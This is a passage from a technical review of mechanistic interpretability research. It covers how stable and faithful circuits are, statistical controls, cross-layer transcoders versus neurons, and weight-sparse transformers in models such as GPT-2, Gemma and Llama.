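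Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise, so many parts of a network can get them all right. Testing on thousands of varied sentences would rule out more candidate circuits, and a completeness test would probably reject circuits that omit a redundant route. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that task also has only two answers. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

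They also consider whether it matters that different circuits can explain the same behaviour. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two circuits both allow a researcher to predict and control a model, either may be good enough. But this argument holds only for uses that someone has tested. Two explanations that give the same predictions for every known prompt may give different ones for a new prompt, and safety researchers often want explanations so that they can anticipate new situations.

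### Unstable circuits and missing controls

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found in real language models change when the data or settings change. They repeated the circuit search on 100 random resamples of each dataset, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. The average overlap between two circuits was only 0.561, calculated as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Rewording the prompts or generating new ones changed the circuits less, with overlaps of about 0.8.

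Some changes in settings replaced almost the whole circuit. On the greater-than task in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges. One disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts and the other on 19%, but they shared only three of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086.

The difference in size explains part of this, since a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 can't have an overlap above 0.36. On the other two tasks, the circuits' outputs differed from this model's on more than two thirds of prompts, so their instability is little evidence about circuits that work. The researchers also point out that instability doesn't prove several circuits are correct, because noise could produce it too. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With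 attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

One tentative proposal is to call a circuit stable only if its overlap across resamples is at least 0.8. A circuit below that level may still have a stable core, because the overlap measure gives trivial edges the same weight as essential ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for statistical controls throughout the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity tracked the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

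The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of its activations correlated weakly with whether a film review was positive, though a standard correction would remove these correlations. A simple classifier also predicted the sentiment of reviews from the activations, and the correction would not remove this result. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a classifier can learn to predict sentiment from its activations even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

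The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on comparable networks that lack the supposed mechanism, such as networks with random weights. If the trained model gives a stronger result than each of 20 such networks, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Researchers should also report their uncertainty and, if several explanations fit equally well, all of those explanations.

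The paper answers several objections. It argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm, and that better methods will find it, still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but sometimes two explanations are equally simple. Researchers who care only about practical usefulness still need controls, because a method can appear useful by chance.

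Random networks are a less informative control for some circuits than for others. For example, a network with random weights cannot name the recipient in a sentence, so there is no such behaviour to explain. The control matters more for feature labels, because sparse autoencoders also find apparently interpretable features in random transformers. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test on the original model.

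### Perturbing the original model

A local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on its prompt because error nodes make up the difference. A more informative test is whether the two models still agree after someone disturbs them. Ameisen and colleagues call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness and tested it in three ways.

One test of attribution graphs ablated individual features and measured how the original model's output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, over all direct and indirect paths, predicted this change significantly better than its direct edges or its activation did. The indirect paths therefore contain real information about the original model.

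They then compared, for pairs of features, the influence of one feature on the other in the graph with the effect of ablating the first on the second in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the pairs correctly. This is good evidence for graphs in general, but many individual connections could still be wrong. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects.

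In a third, broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared everything that changed afterwards. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, equivalent to an angle of 37°. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, little more than this difference in direction would produce by itself.

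The replacement model's errors grew over later layers. The directions of its effects drifted gradually from the original model's, but their sizes became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is layer norm, which rescales a disturbed residual stream in the original model but stays fixed in the replacement. Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but they did worse on the size of effects and perhaps slightly worse on direction, so good reconstruction is not enough to make a graph faithful.

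### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

If errors accumulate from layer to layer, short paths should be easier to trust. But a path in a graph can also be short because the CLT has left out a step. A small network with two MLP layers shows how. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 (true) or −1 (false), and it checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

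$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

Neuron $e$, for example, is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The answer therefore depends on a chain of two steps, from the inputs to the first-layer neurons and from those to $i$.

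A CLT can reproduce both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without this chain. With enough features and a strong sparsity penalty, training produced a CLT with eight working features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four activate when a pair does not differ. The CLT is in effect a lookup table, and its graph connects the inputs directly to the answer, with no link from the intermediate results to the answer.

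The CLT's graph wrongly predicts that $i$ would still be correct if someone erased the values of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ before the second layer read them. In the real network, $i$ would then always be 0. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the two steps separate, because a feature in the first layer could not write to the second layer's output.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. It is roughly a count of active features, so it increases less when an active feature writes to another layer than when a second feature activates there. The penalty also depends on the length of each feature's decoder vectors, concatenated into a single vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4.

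There are signs of the same tendency in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT features' contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth.

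The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. Gemma-2-2B can reproduce the text of the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs alongside features specific to "sell". Suppressing the verb-list features made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the model's predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT graph has no equivalent features and makes the continuation look like pure memorisation. The intervention supports the per-layer account, but nobody knows the true circuit, and per-layer transcoders could introduce steps that the model doesn't have.

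Ameisen and colleagues defend shorter paths because successive layers often just amplify the same feature, as in their chain of Copenhagen features, but they acknowledge that merging the copies can hide real interactions. Interrupting the signal between layers could test whether merging is harmless. Most of the feature's effect should remain if later layers only repeat it, but the behaviour should break if they turn it into something new, in which case the graph ought to show two steps.

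CLTs do not always remove intermediate steps. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph kept the Texas step, and interventions supported that step. The graph also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Some of that shortcut could come from the CLT's bias toward short paths, so the graph alone is weak evidence that the model uses it.

### The greater-than circuit traced again

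Attribution graphs can also be checked against a known circuit in a real language model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses a CLT for GPT-2 small with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time. Goodfire's researchers traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and compared the result with the greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by patching.

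The broad outline matched that of the original circuit, with information flowing from the "11" in the start year to the last position, where features in later layers promoted larger years. One of these features was also active before the largest number in lists of prices, percentages and measurements, so it seems to respond to more than dates. The researchers found this without the long series of patching experiments used to identify that circuit.

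The individual features were less like the neurons of the original study. Goodfire ran the prompt with each possible start year and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year. Some features barely depended on the start year. One of these, the strongest input to the logit for "18", promoted years above 12, and especially those above 60, so it would support 1762 as the end of a war that started in 1790.

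Other features were narrow. One contributed only for start years from 6 to 14, where it promoted end years between about 10 and 30. Another contributed only when the start year was 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than parts of a general comparison, and they resemble the lookup features in graphs of addition. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

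Several features followed patterns with no clear counterpart in the original circuit. One promoted even end years after odd start years and was the sixth most influential feature for the logit of "20". In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as the "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites. Another feature promoted multiples of five, and a third promoted numbers ending in 2 when the start year ended in 1.

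Part of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, which would have filtered out features that matter only for 1711. The calculation also covers only a feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later features. A feature that looks insensitive to the start year on its own might be part of a group that is sensitive to it.

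Goodfire reports no interventions on these features, so it is unknown whether GPT-2 uses something like the even-number feature or the CLT introduced it. Suppressing that feature's direction in the original model would be a simple test. If GPT-2 uses it, even end years should become less likely when the start year is odd.

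## Circuits made of neurons, and models trained to have few connections

The doubt about the even-number feature comes from Goodfire tracing GPT-2 through a second network. A circuit made of the model's own neurons avoids this doubt and needs no error nodes. Researchers adopted learned features because circuits of neurons seemed too large and muddled to read, but recent comparisons suggest they seemed that way partly because of how researchers had measured neurons.

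### Activations and outputs

An MLP first computes an activation for each neuron, and a matrix then converts the activations into the output that is added to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with learned features used the coordinates of this output as their "neurons". But a single real neuron typically writes to thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit must include many coordinates to capture that neuron's effect. The activations are a more natural choice because each has its own nonlinearity, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons during training.

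They compared circuits of activations with circuits of outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse features. They ranked nodes on 300 pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", then mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit on 40 new pairs. When they ranked nodes with integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

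A better way of ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap. Relevance propagation replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when it calculates derivatives. Each of Llama's gated neurons has two inputs, $g$ and $u$, and the activation

$$a = g\,\sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $g = 2$ and $u = 3$. Then $\sigma(g)$ is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. Relevance propagation keeps $\sigma(g)$ fixed at 0.88, so multiplying each input by its derivative gives 5.28 for $g$ and 5.28 for $u$. Together these are twice the activation, so the method halves both. Each input then gets 2.64, and the credit adds up to the value it is supposed to explain. The method also fixes attention patterns and the divisor in layer norm, as attribution graphs do.

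One backward pass gives a score for every neuron, whereas integrated gradients needed ten in this experiment. The simplified model is used only to rank the neurons, and the ablation tests are run on the original model. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers measured completeness with the weaker test, in which they ablate only the circuit.

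The attention heads keep running during the test, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The connections are less sparse than the nodes. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed edges, they had to keep about 100,000 of them for a faithfulness of 80%.

### The capital of Texas in neurons

Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoder features. Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons with the highest scores and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into the same six groups as the features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

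Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made it name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

The results are therefore similar across two different models and two kinds of node, which makes it less likely that the Texas step came from the transcoder. But some neurons don't fit their group's label well. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words ending in "un". The researchers also knew which groups to look for, and they left more than 200 neurons unlabelled.

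### Neurons inside transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, using only the most active ones in place of the full MLPs, but their cross-layer transcoders did better. Their experiment tested whether a few neurons can replace the full MLPs, while Arora and colleagues tested which neurons matter for a particular answer. A strongly active neuron may be irrelevant to the answer, and thousands of weakly active ones may together make a necessary contribution. Dropping the weakly active neurons removes that contribution entirely, including the average that mean ablation would preserve.

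*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeated the first kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. The most active neurons alone again did badly, with a larger reconstruction error than a constant guess at the average output. But with one linear map trained to correct these neurons' output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs much better. The comparison of predictions favours the neurons, because the map was trained partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct. It still shows that much of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on what the model predicts.

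Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of one neuron, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations but made up only 6% to 37% of the features. They were much rarer in early layers. The pattern was similar across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

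These features include some from known circuits. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, and transcoders for this model contain matching features. Ablating those features' contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

To measure faithfulness, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their responses had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone matched the MLP equally well, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Part of this gap is expected, because the MLP's response is a sum of one term per neuron. But if the other features captured real combinations of neurons, they should have contributed more.

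The non-neuron features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders from different random starting points, 9,800 of the 32,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, the number of matches rose only to 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the non-neuron features had barely moved from their random starting values.

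Transcoders do separate some things that neurons mix. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on the phrase, but almost no such neurons. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons that each had several meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into features specific to red. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such features. Preliminary evidence suggests that in cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers resemble neurons less, which fits the concern that these transcoders can skip steps in the model's computation.

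### Are networks already legible?

Cammarata argues that researchers rarely need to untangle neurons. One classic example of superposition was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Another classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata reports that none do.

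The proposed alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who sees only the end result would think the first and last are unrelated, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated things, so the broader neurons are good evidence against it in these image models. The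 evidence for language models is less direct. Beyond the 90% of neuron poles with one main job in Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Predicting how strongly a neuron responds to each token is harder. Simulated activations undid 73% of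 the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

A neuron's output may be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" on both. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

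Critics doubt that this makes whole models understandable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes two of them, who offer judgements rather than tests. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the researcher's post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

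inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, offers measurements. The experiment applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left out an MLP that is always active in their model. Including it raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. A large number of neurons does not make any one of them harder to interpret, but it does limit how much a small circuit can explain. The 257 neurons for the Texas question account for one answer and could not run the model.

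testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that ordinary text is the wrong test, since safety researchers need explanations that hold for unfamiliar inputs such as gibberish and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Nor do clean neurons rule out superposition in the residual stream, where features can overlap even if each neuron has one job.

### Training with most weights at zero

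A neuron with thousands of connections is hard to trace, even if the neuron itself is easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code so that few connections remained. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of entries they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

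They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. To find a circuit, they learned which nodes to keep, aiming to do the task well with as few as possible, and mean-ablated the others. Each node is small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge is a single weight. At equal task performance, circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error.

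One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues describe all of its 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to look, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
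3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, which raises the logit for the matching mark.

This comes close to a weight-level account, but only for this task. The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A circuit that counts brackets led to a more surprising prediction, that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. To tell whether a list is nested, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a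 comment before a flat list makes the model mistake the list for a nested one.

Successful predictions like these are better evidence than the circuits' small size. The search for a circuit selects nodes for good performance on the task, not for agreement with the full model's steps, so it could find a set of nodes that solves the task differently. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results and found evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues also say that mean ablation is not enough to establish faithfulness and that stricter tests are necessary.

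Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* treats this inefficiency as necessary for removing the interference that makes global maps of transcoder features hard to read.

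Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to study an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention layer and MLP. Training required mixtures of dense and sparse layers to make the same predictions as the dense model. In one test, they replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used dense models with only four layers.

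### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters at the words "import" and "from".

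To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would explain nothing. These are the shares of nonzero weights in the MLPs that passed on one new sample of text, and those that passed reliably across ten:

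| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Python model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so weights with more abstract functions fail the test. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. But rules can show detail that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

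### Making existing weights sparse

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to get sparse connections without training a new model. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (h \cdot A_i)\, B_i.$$

Here $h$ is the input, $A_i$ is a column of $A$ and $B_i$ is a row of $B$. Each term is a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, so researchers can ablate it like a feature. They replaced one MLP matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B. At equal prediction error, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data as training transcoders. But counting edges favours this method, because transcoder training limits the number of active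 features but not their connections.

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had about 27 million nonzero weights. About 68% of the weights were zero, a much smaller share than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The converted model's loss was initially 3.90, so the approximation errors had built up across layers. Further training of its nonzero values on 20.6 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the other model, which used 2.9 billion tokens. The retrained model may compute its predictions differently from the original GPT-2.
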